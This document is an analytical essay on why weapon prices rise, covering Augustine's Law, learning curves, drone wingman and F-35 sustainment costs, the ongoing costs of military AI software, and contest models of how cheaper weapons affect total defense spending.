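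A fourfold rise per decade is about 15 percent a year. In *Augustine's Law*, Johnstone (2022) estimated from Augustine's charts that the price of one aircraft would equal the defense budget at about $800 billion, a sum the budget has already passed. Augustine used the prices governments paid at the time, so his 15 percent includes inflation. He did not adjust for the number of aircraft built, although long production runs make each one cheaper, and he did not make clear which costs his unit price covered. In the doctoral thesis *The Changing Cost of Defence Systems*, Jefferis (2024) adds that Augustine gave no sources and that his chart has no aircraft entering service between 1920 and 1940. Jefferis also doubts that a Wright biplane and an F-18 belong in one series, since their makers had little in common except that they built aircraft.

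Johnstone, who works for Lockheed, the builder of the F-22 and F-35, redid the calculation for 23 American jet fighters that entered service between 1949 and 2016. He compared the cost of the hundredth aircraft of each type in 2018 dollars, which removes inflation and most of the effect of how many were built. The trend line rose from about $2 million to $134 million, or 6.6 percent a year. Part of that rise came from fighters getting bigger, and the cost per pound of empty weight rose 4.4 percent a year.

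Augustine's line has failed as a forecast. Counting back from $800 billion in 2054 at a factor of four per decade gives a price of about $4 billion for a fighter in 2016. The F-35 reached initial operating capability that year at an average of $140 million, excluding research and development, according to CSIS's *Updating Augustine’s Law*. Including development would not close the gap. Augustine nevertheless told The Economist in 2010 that prices were right on target, and CSIS wrote in 2024 that the story is much the same with or without inflation. Fighter prices have kept rising, but if they grow at Johnstone's real rate and the budget stays at its 2026 size after inflation, one fighter would not cost the whole budget until the 2150s.

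### How fast prices rise

Hove and Lillekvelland collected about 280 prices for ten kinds of weapon from public sources in many countries. They first measured how fast real prices rose, then how much of the rise was left after controlling for features they could measure, such as weight, speed, range and the total number produced. The doubling times below follow from their rates.

| Weapon | Real rise per year | Years to double | Rise after controls | Years to double |
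|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport aircraft | 7.4% | 10 | 3.1% | 23 |
| Fighters | 7.0% | 10 | 3.9% | 18 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 5.2% | 14 | 2.1% | 33 |
| Submarines | 4.5% | 16 | 1.7% | 41 |
| Helicopters | 2.5% | 28 | 0.6% | 116 |
| Frigates | 2.4% | 29 | 0.8% | 87 |
| Tanks | 2.1% | 33 | 1.1% | 63 |
| Small arms | 1.2% | 58 | | |

Prices double every five years on Augustine's line, but even the fastest-rising weapons in the table take twice as long. Fighter prices rose about 10 percent a year until 1960 and about 4 percent a year afterward, so a series that starts with the earliest aircraft, as Augustine's did, gives a lot of weight to the years of fastest growth.

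By comparison, service members get more expensive by 2 percent a year. If a machine's yearly purchase cost is half the cost of the people it replaces, and the price of its successors rises 7 percent a year, its cost advantage disappears in about 15 years. At 4 percent the advantage lasts more than 35 years, and at the tank's 2.1 percent it lasts more or less indefinitely. An army that automates its tanks therefore has much less to fear from rising prices than an air force that automates its fighters.

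The controlled rates are less certain than they look in the table. They come from principal component regression, a method that merges traits that rise together, such as weight and range, into a few combined variables. Six versions of the calculation gave similar results for fighters, from 3.7 to 4.5 percent a year. For tanks, the results ranged from a fall of 1.7 percent a year to a rise of 2.1 percent, so it isn't clear that a tank of constant quality has become more expensive at all. The underlying prices also mix different definitions of cost. For example, in 2011 prices, an F-22 cost about $200 million to produce and $381 million with its development included.

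### More expensive, or just better?

A new fighter costs more than an old one partly because it does more. In Johnstone's figures for a fighter of constant weight, the price of the hundredth aircraft rises from $12 million in the first jet generation to $113 million in the fifth, a little over ninefold. If one fifth-generation fighter can do the work of ten first-generation ones, military power has not become more expensive.

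Researchers disagree about how much of the rise better quality explains. Augustine thought that price tracked the passage of time more closely than it tracked speed, weight or any other technical measure. But Johnstone compared prices across the first four generations with a performance score from a 1980 study, which combines payload, range, maneuverability and other traits, and found that the score accounted for about 85 percent of the variation in price. In *Defence Equipment Cost Inflation in Europe*, written for the European Defence Agency, Davies, Bangert and Watson (2015) concluded that better performance entirely explains the rise for most categories of equipment. Yet an earlier British study that Davies also led found that controlling for performance lowered the rate of increase for combat aircraft only from 5.8 to 5.7 percent a year.

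Some of the rise in cost that remains after controls probably reflects quality that nobody has measured well. Hove and Lillekvelland, for example, had no variable for stealth. Some of the rise may be waste. Nobody has a good way to tell the two apart because there is no measure of the monetary value of defense output, as Hartley (2022) points out in *Augustine, costs and defense industries*.

A weapon's quality affects the budget only if a government responds by buying fewer, as Britain did. Hartley, an economist at the University of York, notes that the Royal Air Force had about 1,000 Hunter fighters in 1955 and 160 Typhoons in 2021. Davies and colleagues found that the British defense budget had stayed remarkably constant in real terms for sixty years. Rising unit costs there shrank the force but had little effect on total spending. The United States has also bought fewer fighters. According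 to CSIS, the Pentagon planned to buy 86 in fiscal 2025, 72 percent fewer than in 1985.

### Why weapons don't get cheaper the way televisions do

Many civilian products get better and cheaper at the same time. Hove and Lillekvelland give the example of a family that replaces a 28-inch tube television with a 40-inch flat screen for the same price. The family could also have bought another 28-inch set for less. An air force can't easily buy its old model again, because a fighter that was excellent in 1980 may lose to one built in 2020. Economists call a fighter a tournament good because its value depends on its quality relative to the rival's. Televisions would be tournament goods too if only the largest half of those in an apartment building worked. Residents would then keep buying bigger ones, and prices would climb.

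Hove and Lillekvelland borrow a model of competition among employees to show how much a country would pay for quality. Let μ be what it invests, C(μ) the cost of that investment, P the probability of winning, and W₁ and W₂ the payoffs from winning and losing. The country does best by investing until

C′(μ) = (∂P/∂μ) × (W₁ − W₂)

A military should keep improving a weapon until the last improvement costs as much as it is worth. An improvement's worth is its effect on the chance of winning, multiplied by the difference in value between winning and losing. Both numbers can be large for a fighter, since the better aircraft may give its side control of the air. They are small for a truck, because slightly worse trucks rarely decide a war. The same reasoning applies to football clubs, which need better players than their opponents have. The world record transfer fee rose 6.7 percent a year after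 inflation, close to the rate for fighters.

Two countries in such a contest can both pay more and gain nothing. Philip Pugh, a British analyst of naval costs, found that the penetrating power of battleship guns and the resistance of battleship armor each improved about fourfold over the period he studied, which left neither ahead. Malcolm Chalmers, another British defense analyst, objected that rising prices burden the rival as well, so escalation need not weaken either side. That is a fair point about the balance of power, but both countries still pay the higher prices.

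Competition pushes designers toward the limits of what is technically possible, where each improvement costs more than the last. In 1978 dollars, a basic fighter radar with a range of 15 nautical miles cost about $100,000, one that could also guide weapons and had a 20-mile range cost $225,000, and one with a 100-mile range cost $600,000. A RAND analysis of the price increase from the F-15A of 1975 to the F-22A of 2005 found that wages, materials and equipment added about 3.5 percent a year, less than some measures of inflation. Penney (2016), in *An Overview of the Defence and Peace Economics Special Issue*, a summary for Canada's defense department, reports that the increase came largely from customer requirements, above all much greater complexity.

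Small production runs raise the price of each aircraft because development costs about the same whether a government buys 200 or 2,000. In Hartley's inflation-adjusted figures, a Spitfire airframe cost £9,700 in 1940 and a Lightning jet airframe cost £160,000 in 1959. British factories built 20,351 Spitfires and 337 Lightnings. Higher prices lead governments to order fewer aircraft, which raises the price again. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Drivers of Defence Cost Inflation* (2022) describes this as a vicious cycle that also shrinks the industry, because companies leave when orders run out.

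Mergers have left fewer defense companies, so each faces less pressure to hold prices down. In the United States, Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. But market power explains high prices better than rising ones. It would keep pushing prices up only if suppliers kept getting stronger, and they still have to deal with a government that is often their only customer. Hove and Lillekvelland thought the net effect was impossible to quantify.

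Cost growth comes mostly from optimistic estimates. The UK Ministry of Defence lists several reasons for them. The armed services compete for a fixed budget, and projects that promise a lot for little money are more likely to get in. Contractors can bid low because governments rarely cancel a project once it is under way. The officials who approved it have usually moved to other jobs by the time the bills arrive. Optimism can also feed escalation. If planners choose a level of performance expecting technology to improve quickly, and it improves slowly, they have to pay much more for the same performance or accept less. In a case study of the F-35 in the journal Defense ARJ (2023), Stanley Horowitz and Bruce Harmon concluded that planners who use general inflation to predict the price of future tactical aircraft are likely to underestimate it seriously.

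### How far mass production can bring prices down

The main force pulling prices down is practice. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright reported that each time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the labor needed to build one more fell by about 20 percent. Engineers call this an 80 percent learning curve, and the formula is

Y = aX^(−b)

where Y is the hours for a given aircraft, a is the hours for the first one, X is the number built so far, and b sets how fast the hours fall. If the first aircraft takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800 and the fourth 640. Newer aircraft have shown less learning. Hartley gives 88 percent for the F-15, 85.4 percent for the F-22 and 91 percent for the F-35. Shorter runs may be one reason and automated factories another, since a robot does not get faster with practice the way a worker does.

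| Aircraft built | Hours on an 80% curve | Hours on a 91% curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2nd | 800 | 910 |
| 4th | 640 | 828 |
| 8th | 512 | 754 |
| 100th | 227 | 534 |
| 1,000th | 108 | 391 |

Learning lowers the price of a weapon within a generation, but the next generation starts at a higher price. In Johnstone's data, each new generation raised the price of the hundredth aircraft by an average of 57 percent at constant weight. If the whole price fell along an 80 percent learning curve, a factory would have to build about 400 of the new aircraft before one cost as little as the hundredth of the old type. On a 91 percent curve, it would have to build about 2,750. Both figures are too low, because the curve describes labor hours, and much of the price of a modern fighter is for engines, electronics and materials that the manufacturer buys from others.

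*Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021), a paper on forecasting energy costs, warns that the curve holds only for technologies already on the market. Before that, costs may even rise as engineers discover what the product needs. The most ambitious military drones have been at that earlier stage for the past decade.

### Large drones so far

Removing the crew does not by itself make an aircraft cheap to buy. Each Global Hawk cost 78 percent as much to acquire as a crewed Poseidon patrol plane. It has no cockpit, but it still needs large wings, a jet engine, long-range sensors and a satellite link. The Air Force also needed only a few dozen, so the cost was spread over few aircraft.

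Collaborative Combat Aircraft are the Pentagon's main attempt to keep costs down. These jet drones fly beside crewed fighters, carry sensors or weapons, and take over some of the most dangerous work. The Air Force wants thousands. Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, estimated that each would cost $25 million to $30 million, compared with $300 million for the crewed fighter the Air Force was then planning. The drone would cost about a fifth as much as an F-35.

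The program has moved quickly. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded the first production contracts to Anduril and General Atomics (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). The first Fury drone from Anduril's Ohio factory left the line by the end of July (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). Anduril says the line can build up to 150 a year (The Jerusalem Post, *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*). In October, General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help it meet what Trevithick (2026, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*) called surging Air Force demand over the next six years.

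The amount of learning this produces depends on how many aircraft are ordered. At full speed, Anduril would need almost seven years to build 1,000. The thousandth would take about half as much labor as the hundredth if the factory followed Wright's curve, and 27 percent less than the hundredth if it followed the F-35's. *USAF’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force asked for about $1 billion for the program in fiscal 2027. At Kendall's price, that would buy at most 40 aircraft even if none of it went to development, and two companies would share the order.

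A direct predecessor of the program, the Low-Cost Attritable Aircraft Program, aimed for a drone that cost $3 million. ("Attritable" means cheap enough that commanders can afford to lose it.) CSIS noted that the expected price of a low-cost autonomous fighter had risen about tenfold in eight years, or roughly 30 percent a year, twice Augustine's rate. This isn't strictly escalation, because the $3 million was a goal for a simpler aircraft that the Air Force never bought in quantity. But it does show how quickly a cheap drone becomes expensive once planners want it to fight alongside the best fighters.

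### Will drones that replace fighters cost as much as fighters?

Hartley wrote that drones could replace expensive fighters, but that by the time they are good enough to do so, they might cost just as much. A pilot's seat and oxygen supply account for little of a modern fighter's cost. Stealth, low weight, powerful engines and advanced sensors account for much more, and a drone that has to survive against the same enemy needs most of them. If the successors to a $27.5 million drone rose in price by 7 percent a year, the long-run trend for fighters, they would cost $300 million in about 35 years.

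The price history of guided missiles supports his view. Missiles have never carried crews, and armies buy them in larger numbers than aircraft, so of the weapons with long price records, they are the most like drones. Pugh found in 1993 that their real unit cost had risen 11 percent a year, the same as for fighters. When he compared cost per unit of weight in 2007, missiles rose 8 percent a year, the fastest of any weapon in his study, and fighters rose 4 percent. The 11 percent is probably too high, because Pugh's 1993 rates are much higher than later researchers' for almost everything. Still, having no crew did not stop missile costs from rising.

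The best reply is that government buying practices cause much of the expense, and that new companies can avoid it. CSIS compares the drone program with SpaceX. NASA entered the specifications of the company's Falcon 9 rocket into a cost model that it and the Air Force used. The model estimated that development would cost $3.98 billion under NASA's usual methods and $1.7 billion under a more commercial approach. SpaceX had spent about $400 million, including the cost of its earlier rocket, Falcon 1. The estimates were four to ten times too high because the model was based on existing contractors' practices. Among military projects, the UK Ministry of Defence counts Sweden's Gripen fighter as a rare case of a new design that held cost escalation down.

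Rockets are an imperfect comparison for combat drones because a rocket is not much of a tournament good. A satellite operator wants a certain weight in orbit at the lowest price, and a competitor's better rocket doesn't make the first one fail. A combat drone has to face an enemy that is trying to defeat it. SpaceX's record is good evidence that Anduril could build a given drone for far less than a traditional contractor would, but weaker evidence that the Air Force will be content with the same drone in 2040. If the prices of drones and crewed fighters rise at the same rate, though, drones will still cost a tenth as much. Hartley's warning comes true only if drone prices rise faster, which is likely if the Air Force keeps giving drones more of the fighter's work.

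### Small drones

Small drones have a better chance of staying cheap. Manufacturers can build them by the thousand and buy their cameras, batteries and chips from civilian industries where prices fall as quality rises. A planning guide from the Norwegian institute, reproduced by Hove and Lillekvelland, sets an expected escalation rate according to how many units factories build, how much the latest technology matters, and how likely the weapon is to be lost in battle. For weapons built in small numbers where the latest technology matters most, such as fighters, the guide gives 4 to 8 percent a year. For weapons built in large numbers, it gives 1 to 4 percent if the latest technology matters most and 0 to 2 percent if it matters less. A Swedish study found that the real price of uniforms, a simpler product, even fell by 1 percent a year.

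The price of a small drone that drops grenades on trucks could rise as slowly as that of small arms, which has taken almost 60 years to double in real terms. But enemies jam drones and shoot them down, as both sides do in Ukraine, so militaries keep adding parts, such as better radios or chips that can steer without a radio signal. Civilian mass production makes those parts cheaper, but militaries still face pressure to add more of them. Davies and colleagues suggested in 2015 that European navies could launch small combat drones from ships they already had instead of buying aircraft carriers and jets they could not afford. That would save money even if drone prices rose quickly, because the carriers and jets cost so much more to begin with.

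Governments can also slow rising costs by improving the weapons they have. Seymour Deitchman, an American defense analyst, estimated in 1979 that upgrading the parts of an existing weapon raised its cost less than half as fast as replacing it with a new one. The Air Force has set up the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program to make upgrades easy. It buys the software that flies the missions separately from the aircraft, so better software could go into an old airframe, and six other companies will compete to develop it. That would keep the purchase price down, but part of the cost of each new generation would become a yearly bill for upgrades.

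## What do software and upkeep cost after the purchase?

The United States expects to spend more than three times as much on running its F-35 fighters as on developing and buying them. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) estimates $485 billion for development and purchase, and at least $1.58 trillion for operation and sustainment over the program's 77-year life. For each of the 2,470 planned aircraft, that is about $196 million to develop and buy and $640 million to run.

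Inflation exaggerates the gap between upkeep and purchase costs, because both totals include price increases up to the year of each payment and the last payments fall in the 2080s. The F-35 program office expects upkeep for each Air Force jet to cost $7.4 million a year in constant 2012 dollars once the fleet reaches full strength. Over 30 years that would come to $222 million, compared with an average purchase price of about $140 million, excluding development. The two figures may not use the same price year, but upkeep would still be roughly three-fifths of the total.

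The crewed F-35 is a useful guide to what an uncrewed fighter would cost to run. If each jet needed two pilots, and each pilot cost the Pentagon the full cost of employing a captain, the pair would cost about $418,000 a year, less than 6 percent of the jet's upkeep. Most of the rest goes to mechanics, fuel, spare parts, overhauls and modifications. A drone with a similar engine, stealth coating and sensors would need nearly all of that spending if it flew as often.

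### The yearly bill

Each service has set a target for what it can afford to spend on each F-35 per year. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) compares those targets with the program office's 2025 estimates for the mid-2030s, when the services plan to operate the jets at full strength. The figures are in millions of 2012 dollars.

| Aircraft | Expected cost per jet | Affordable cost per jet | Planned jets in 2036 | Yearly gap for the fleet |
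|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force F-35A | 7.4 | 6.8 | 1,077 | 646 |
| Marine Corps F-35B | 7.4 | 6.8 | 257 | 154 |
| Marine Corps F-35C | 8.3 | 6.8 | 94 | 141 |
| Navy F-35C | 8.5 | 7.5 | 278 | 278 |
| Total | | | 1,706 | 1,219 |

The F-35 fleet would cost about $13 billion a year, 10 percent more than the services say they can afford. Two years earlier, estimated costs had met every target except the one for the Marine Corps F-35C, because the Air Force had raised its target and the services had planned to fly less. The services then added flight hours back to their plans, and estimated costs again exceeded the targets.

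Other aircraft show the same link between cost and use. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2022) covers 49 types of military aircraft, which cost about $54 billion to operate and support in fiscal 2020. That was $2.9 billion less than in 2011 after inflation, largely because the services had fewer aircraft and flew them less, even though maintenance cost $1.2 billion more.

### Parts, mechanics and records

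The American F-35 fleet grew from about 450 jets in fiscal 2021 to more than 800 in fiscal 2025. Over the same period, the share of time that a jet could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67 to 44 percent. At those rates, about 300 jets could fly a mission on an average day in 2021 and about 350 in 2025, a gain of about 50 from some 350 added aircraft. Air Force officials blamed the 2025 drop on scarce parts, corrosion work and new jets that arrived without working software.

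The program office traces the problem to the services' early decision to spend money on aircraft before they had built enough capacity to repair them. It now wants $13.7 billion more for sustainment from 2026 through 2031 than the services had planned to spend. Of that, $7.3 billion would go to spare parts and repair materials, $3.3 billion to operation and maintenance, and $3.1 billion to procurement, including new repair capacity at depots. For 2027 through 2031, the services had budgeted $38.1 billion, a quarter less than the estimated need of $50.8 billion. The 2027 budget request would cover 97 percent of the need if Congress approves it and later budgets keep to it.

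In June 2026 Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, who runs the F-35 program, conceded to senators that the jet had outgrown its support system, according to Military Times' *F-35 program chief warns fleet has outgrown its support system* (2026).

The shortage is of people as well as money. Trained mechanics are scarce for three of the five aircraft whose problems GAO describes in its summary, including the F-35. The F-35 program also needs people to keep good records. GAO found that the Pentagon had no full record of how many F-35 parts it had bought or where they all were, so it could buy parts it already owned. GAO's *F-35 Program*, published in November 2026, counts 26 million parts worth around $31 billion and calls for stronger oversight of them.

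The Autonomic Logistics Information System, or ALIS, was supposed to make this work easier by letting crews order parts, track repairs and plan missions. Its design began in the early 2000s, and it is now slow, hard to use and open to cyberattack. Early in 2020 the program office announced a replacement, the Operational Data Integrated Network, or ODIN. Budget documents showed the new software reaching squadrons from 2023, but Defense Daily's *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025* reported that this had slipped by about two years. For now the Pentagon is paying to maintain ALIS while it builds ODIN. In February 2026 the Navy placed a $47.6 million order with Lockheed Martin for work on both systems through December, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026).

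The new hardware has gone better. An old ALIS server can weigh more than 800 pounds, while the ODIN equipment fits in two cases that together weigh about 140 pounds. The new equipment also costs nearly 30 percent less, according to *F-35 Joint Program Office begins deployment of new logistics hardware*, a notice on DVIDS, the military's media service. That saving applies to a small part of the bill.

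### An upgrade that keeps slipping

The Pentagon is also upgrading the jets. Block 4 is a package of new weapons, radar improvements and other features, many of which depend on a $1.9 billion set of computers, displays and software called Technology Refresh 3, or TR-3. In 2018 the program planned to deliver 66 Block 4 features by 2026 for $10.6 billion. By 2021 the estimate had reached $16.5 billion. The program has since cut some features and expects to finish the rest in 2031 at the earliest. When GAO published its review in September 2025, the reduced version had no cost estimate.

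TR-3 is about three years late. In 2024 Lockheed Martin delivered all 110 of its F-35s late, by an average of 238 days, mainly because of TR-3. Jets piled up at its factory until the program agreed to accept aircraft that could not fight. The program withheld about $5 million per jet, and the services used the jets for training. By the end of September 2025, the services had received 158 jets with TR-3 and none were ready for combat, according to *F-35 Lightning II*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E). To make the new computers stable, the developers had switched off some combat features that already worked on older jets.

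The testing office also compared the last three versions of the software for the older computers. An iteration is one build that testers fly before the developers fix its faults.

| Software version | Iterations planned | Iterations needed | First test flight to delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 months |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 months |
| 30R08 | 3 | at least 13 | more than 45 months |

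The first version arrived with all its planned features, but the second did not and the third will not. In February 2024 testers halted operational testing of the third version because of critical faults and instability, and restarted only part of it in October. During fiscal 2025 they reported 17 faults, many in features that had worked in earlier versions. The program delivered no new combat capability that year.

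Upgrades also put more wear on other hardware. The F-35's engine already works harder than its makers intended in order to supply power and cooling, and Block 4 will need more of both than the designers planned for. Program officials estimate that the extra wear adds $38 billion to the life-cycle cost, more than twice the 2021 estimate for Block 4 itself.

### What military AI adds

A weapon that uses AI also has these costs, plus others that come from how it learns. An image-recognition system, for example, learns from pictures in which people have marked the tanks, trucks and launchers. If the enemy then repaints its vehicles, covers them with netting or builds decoys, the system will make more mistakes until someone collects and labels new pictures and retrains it.

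Labeling images is probably one of the cheaper steps. If analysts spent a minute on each of a million images, the work would take about 16,700 hours, or eight people working for a year, and cost $1.1 million at the average cost of a service member. Even if the enemy changed enough that they had to relabel the whole set every three months, the cost would be under $5 million a year. Secret images cost more to label because the work requires security clearances, which rules out ordinary commercial labeling firms. Collecting the images can cost even more, since someone has to fly over the enemy's equipment.

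Testing is likely to cost much more. Retraining can change how a system behaves in situations unrelated to the new data, so testers have to recheck what it could already do. Ordinary software has this problem too, as the F-35's recurring faults show. The testing office estimates that the F-35 program needs 12 test aircraft to have eight available for most missions. At $7.4 million each per year, 12 jets cost about $89 million a year to operate, and testers also need firing ranges, instruments and simulators. Simulators need a separate model of each software version. Engineers began installing the model of version 30R08 in August 2024 and expect approval in early fiscal 2027 to use it for operational tests. Testing a small drone would cost far less, because testers can afford to crash a few.

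Secure networks require extra equipment and staff. Software trained on classified data has to run on classified systems, so the military often can't use the cheapest commercial service. Specialists also have to test security by trying to break in. The F-35 program planned nine cybersecurity test events for fiscal 2025 but carried out only three, mainly because the test team had lost many people.

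Training an AI system takes a lot of computing for a limited time, while running it takes some every time it analyzes an image or plans a route, so the cost of running it rises with use. A weapon that does its own computing also needs chips, power and cooling, and an old chip may not be able to run new software. Program officials have no plan to give future Block 4 features to F-35s with the older computers.

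Most of these costs depend little on how many weapons use the software. For one machine, the yearly cost is

(P + D/n) / L + s + U/n

If software, data and testing cost $500 million a year regardless of fleet size, the yearly cost for a fleet of 100 drones is $5 million per drone, as much as 35 service members cost. It falls to $500,000 per drone for a fleet of 1,000 and $50,000 for a fleet of 10,000, about a third of the cost of one service member. For comparison, the F-35's Block 4 upgrade would cost about $1.3 billion a year if its $16.5 billion were spread evenly from 2018 to 2031, though that covers weapons and hardware as well as software.

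Automation is therefore most likely to save money when many machines run the same software. If ten kinds of drone each used separate software, the military would pay most of the software costs ten times. The Air Force plans to buy the software for its drone wingmen separately from the airframes, which could help if several models can share it.

### Licenses and ceilings

The military often rents its software. A company keeps the code and charges for access, support and updates, so the payments continue for as long as the military uses the product. The largest recent agreements have ceilings in the billions. A ceiling is the most the government may order under a contract, and the government commits money only when an office places an order.

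In the summer of 2025, the Army announced an agreement with Palantir, a data-software company, worth up to $10 billion over up to ten years. In March 2026, it announced another of up to ten years with Anduril, worth up to $20 billion and covering hardware as well as software. Palantir also supplies the software for Maven, a Pentagon system that uses AI to help find targets in drone video and satellite images. In May 2025, the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the Maven contract from $480 million to almost $1.3 billion, through 2029.

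The last column below shows how many service members would have to leave the payroll, at $142,000 each, to offset a contract that reached its ceiling.

| Agreement | Ceiling | Yearly average at the ceiling | Equivalent service members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army and Palantir | $10 billion over 10 years | $1 billion | 7,000 |
| Army and Anduril | $20 billion over 10 years | $2 billion | 14,100 |
| Maven | $1.275 billion over 5 years | $255 million | 1,800 |

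These contracts don't need to cut that many jobs to be worthwhile. The Palantir agreement combined 75 existing contracts into one, so much of the spending under it may replace earlier spending, and buying in bulk can lower prices. Anduril's hardware may replace more expensive hardware. Even at its ceiling, the larger agreement would cost about 0.2 percent of the 2026 defense budget each year. The risk to the budget is that the Army comes to depend on a product only one company can update, leaving it little choice about the price of renewal.

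### Could AI make software and repairs cheaper?

AI now writes much of the world's commercial software, and engineers have used it to rewrite large programs in days or months. If the Pentagon could do the same, much of the cost described here might shrink. ODIN looks like the best place to start. It is a logistics program that runs on the ground, much like the software businesses use, and the government is writing the code itself to keep control of it. Six years is a long time to spend replacing such a program by today's standards.

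AI could also help with the jets' software. Many of the 17 faults were in features that had worked before, which the testing office took as a sign that the software wasn't checked enough after each change. AI tools are good at writing automatic checks that run on every new version, and catching a fault on a computer costs much less than finding it in flight.

Faster coding lowers only part of an upgrade's cost, though. If writing code makes up 30 percent of the cost and AI cuts that part by 90 percent, the whole upgrade becomes 27 percent cheaper. To save more, the Pentagon would also have to spend less on test flights, simulator approval, security checks and new hardware. Better simulation could replace some flights, but a fault in a fighter's software can kill the pilot or send a weapon to the wrong target, so officials have good reason to demand tests in the air. Secrecy also slows the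 work, because programmers can't paste a stealth fighter's code into a public AI service.

Predicting repairs may offer larger savings, since parts and maintenance cost more than software. Program officials told GAO that maintainers used to wait until parts ran out before ordering more, even though they had data they could have used to predict the need. The program's recovery plan includes better forecasts of which spares to buy.

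Poor records make any forecast less accurate. F-35 pilots sometimes have to restart the jet's mission systems in flight. ALIS can't log those restarts automatically, and pilots have tended not to report them all, so a program trained on its records would underestimate how often the systems fail. The testing office wants ODIN to record restarts automatically. Forecasts also can't fix shortages caused by limited factory capacity. Lockheed Martin found in 2025 that suppliers could not make enough of 48 parts, and some of these, such as the cockpit canopy, are among the main reasons jets can't fly.

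Even a successful forecast may save less money than it appears to. If better planning cut the share of jets short of parts from 25 to 15 percent, about 80 of the 800 American F-35s would return to full use. At $140 million each, those jets would be worth about $11 billion. But the Pentagon would free up that money only if it bought 80 fewer jets, and it requested 85 more in its 2027 budget.

Contractors' control of technical data is another obstacle. F-35 mechanics lack the instructions to repair some corrosion without the manufacturer's help, and program officials said in 2023 that the price of such data and slow negotiations had kept many planned maintenance projects from starting. An AI assistant for mechanics would have the same problem, since it can't explain a repair from a manual the government has no right to use. For new drones, the cheapest time to buy those rights is before the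 first production contract, while companies are still competing for the work. GAO recommended in 2014 that the Pentagon work out which F-35 data it needed and what they would cost. The Pentagon agreed but had not finished by June 2026.

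## If weapons get cheaper, does total spending fall?

Even if engineers cut upkeep and software costs enough that a machine costs less over its whole life than the soldiers or aircraft it replaces, total spending could still rise, because it also depends on how many machines governments buy. If the price of a drone halves, spending on drones falls only if governments buy fewer than twice as many. If the price drops by 90 percent, they must buy fewer than ten times as many for spending to fall.

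The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which purchases grow when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity e is the same at every price, spending is proportional to price^(1 − e), so a price cut lowers spending only when e is below 1. The table shows how a government that used to buy 100 weapons for $1 million each responds when the price halves.

| Elasticity | Weapons bought at half price | Total spending |
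|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $50 million |
| 0.5 | 141 | $71 million |
| 1 | 200 | $100 million |
| 1.5 | 283 | $141 million |

Demand for mine clearing has a low elasticity, because a cleared field doesn't need clearing again. Demand for surveillance is more elastic, as the Air Force's drones showed. Elasticity is harder to estimate for weapons that fight other weapons, because the number a state needs depends on how many its rival has, and the rival can usually buy at the lower price too.

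### Two states and one prize

Economists study this problem with a contest model, which Gordon Tullock used to analyze lobbying and Jack Hirshleifer applied to armed conflict. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) reviews the work that followed.

Two states want the same thing, such as control of a strait, and getting it is worth V to each of them. State 1 buys x₁ weapons and state 2 buys x₂, at a price of c each, which covers the weapon's whole life. State 1's chance of winning is

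x₁^m / (x₁^m + x₂^m)

The exponent m sets how much an advantage in weapons matters. The formula can also give the share of the prize that each state would get if they settled without fighting, since a better-armed state can bargain harder.

State 1 wants to maximize V times its chance of winning, minus what it pays for weapons. It should keep buying until one more weapon adds as much to its expected winnings as the weapon costs:

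V × m × x₁^(m−1) × x₂^m / (x₁^m + x₂^m)² = c

State 2 faces the same choice, so both buy the same number, x. With x in place of x₁ and x₂, the left side shrinks to mV/(4x), which gives

c × x = mV/4

Each state's total spending, c × x, doesn't depend on the price. If V is $400 billion a year and m is 1, each state spends $100 billion a year. At $100 million per weapon, that buys 1,000 weapons. If automation cuts the price to $1 million, the same money buys 100,000, and each state still has a 50 percent chance of winning.

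A state that tried to keep the savings by still buying 1,000 weapons would spend only $1 billion, but it would face 100,000 enemy weapons and have a 1 percent chance of winning. It would save $99 billion and lose $196 billion in expected winnings.

This result holds for m up to 2. Above that, each state would spend more than the V/2 it can expect to win, so it would do better to give up.

If only one state gets the cheaper weapon, total spending falls, but only temporarily. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) shows that two rivals with different costs still spend the same amount. When m is 1, each spends V times the product of the two sides' chances of winning. If one state's price halves, its chance rises to two-thirds and its rival's falls to one-third, so each spends 2V/9 instead of V/4.

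| | Weapons, first state | Weapons, second state | First state's chance | Spending by each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay $100 million per weapon | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | $100 billion |
| First pays $50 million | 1,778 | 889 | 67% | $89 billion |
| Both pay $50 million | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50% | $100 billion |

In the middle row both states spend 11 percent less, but the second state is much worse off. Its expected winnings, net of spending, fall from $100 billion to $44 billion, while the first state's rise to $178 billion. The second state therefore has a strong reason to copy the technology. Once it does, both spend as much as they did at the start and own twice as many weapons.

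### How decisive weapons are, and how much is at stake

Since the price drops out, automation can change spending in this model only through m, V or a lasting advantage for one side. Garfinkel and Skaperdas call m the effectiveness of conflict, while *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) calls it decisiveness. Luck plays a large part in the outcome when m is low, but when m is high the side with more weapons nearly always wins, so each extra weapon is worth more. The spending figures below again assume a prize of $400 billion.

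| m | Chance of winning with twice the rival's weapons | Spending by each state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | $50 billion |
| 1 | 67% | $100 billion |
| 1.5 | 74% | $150 billion |
| 2 | 80% | $200 billion |

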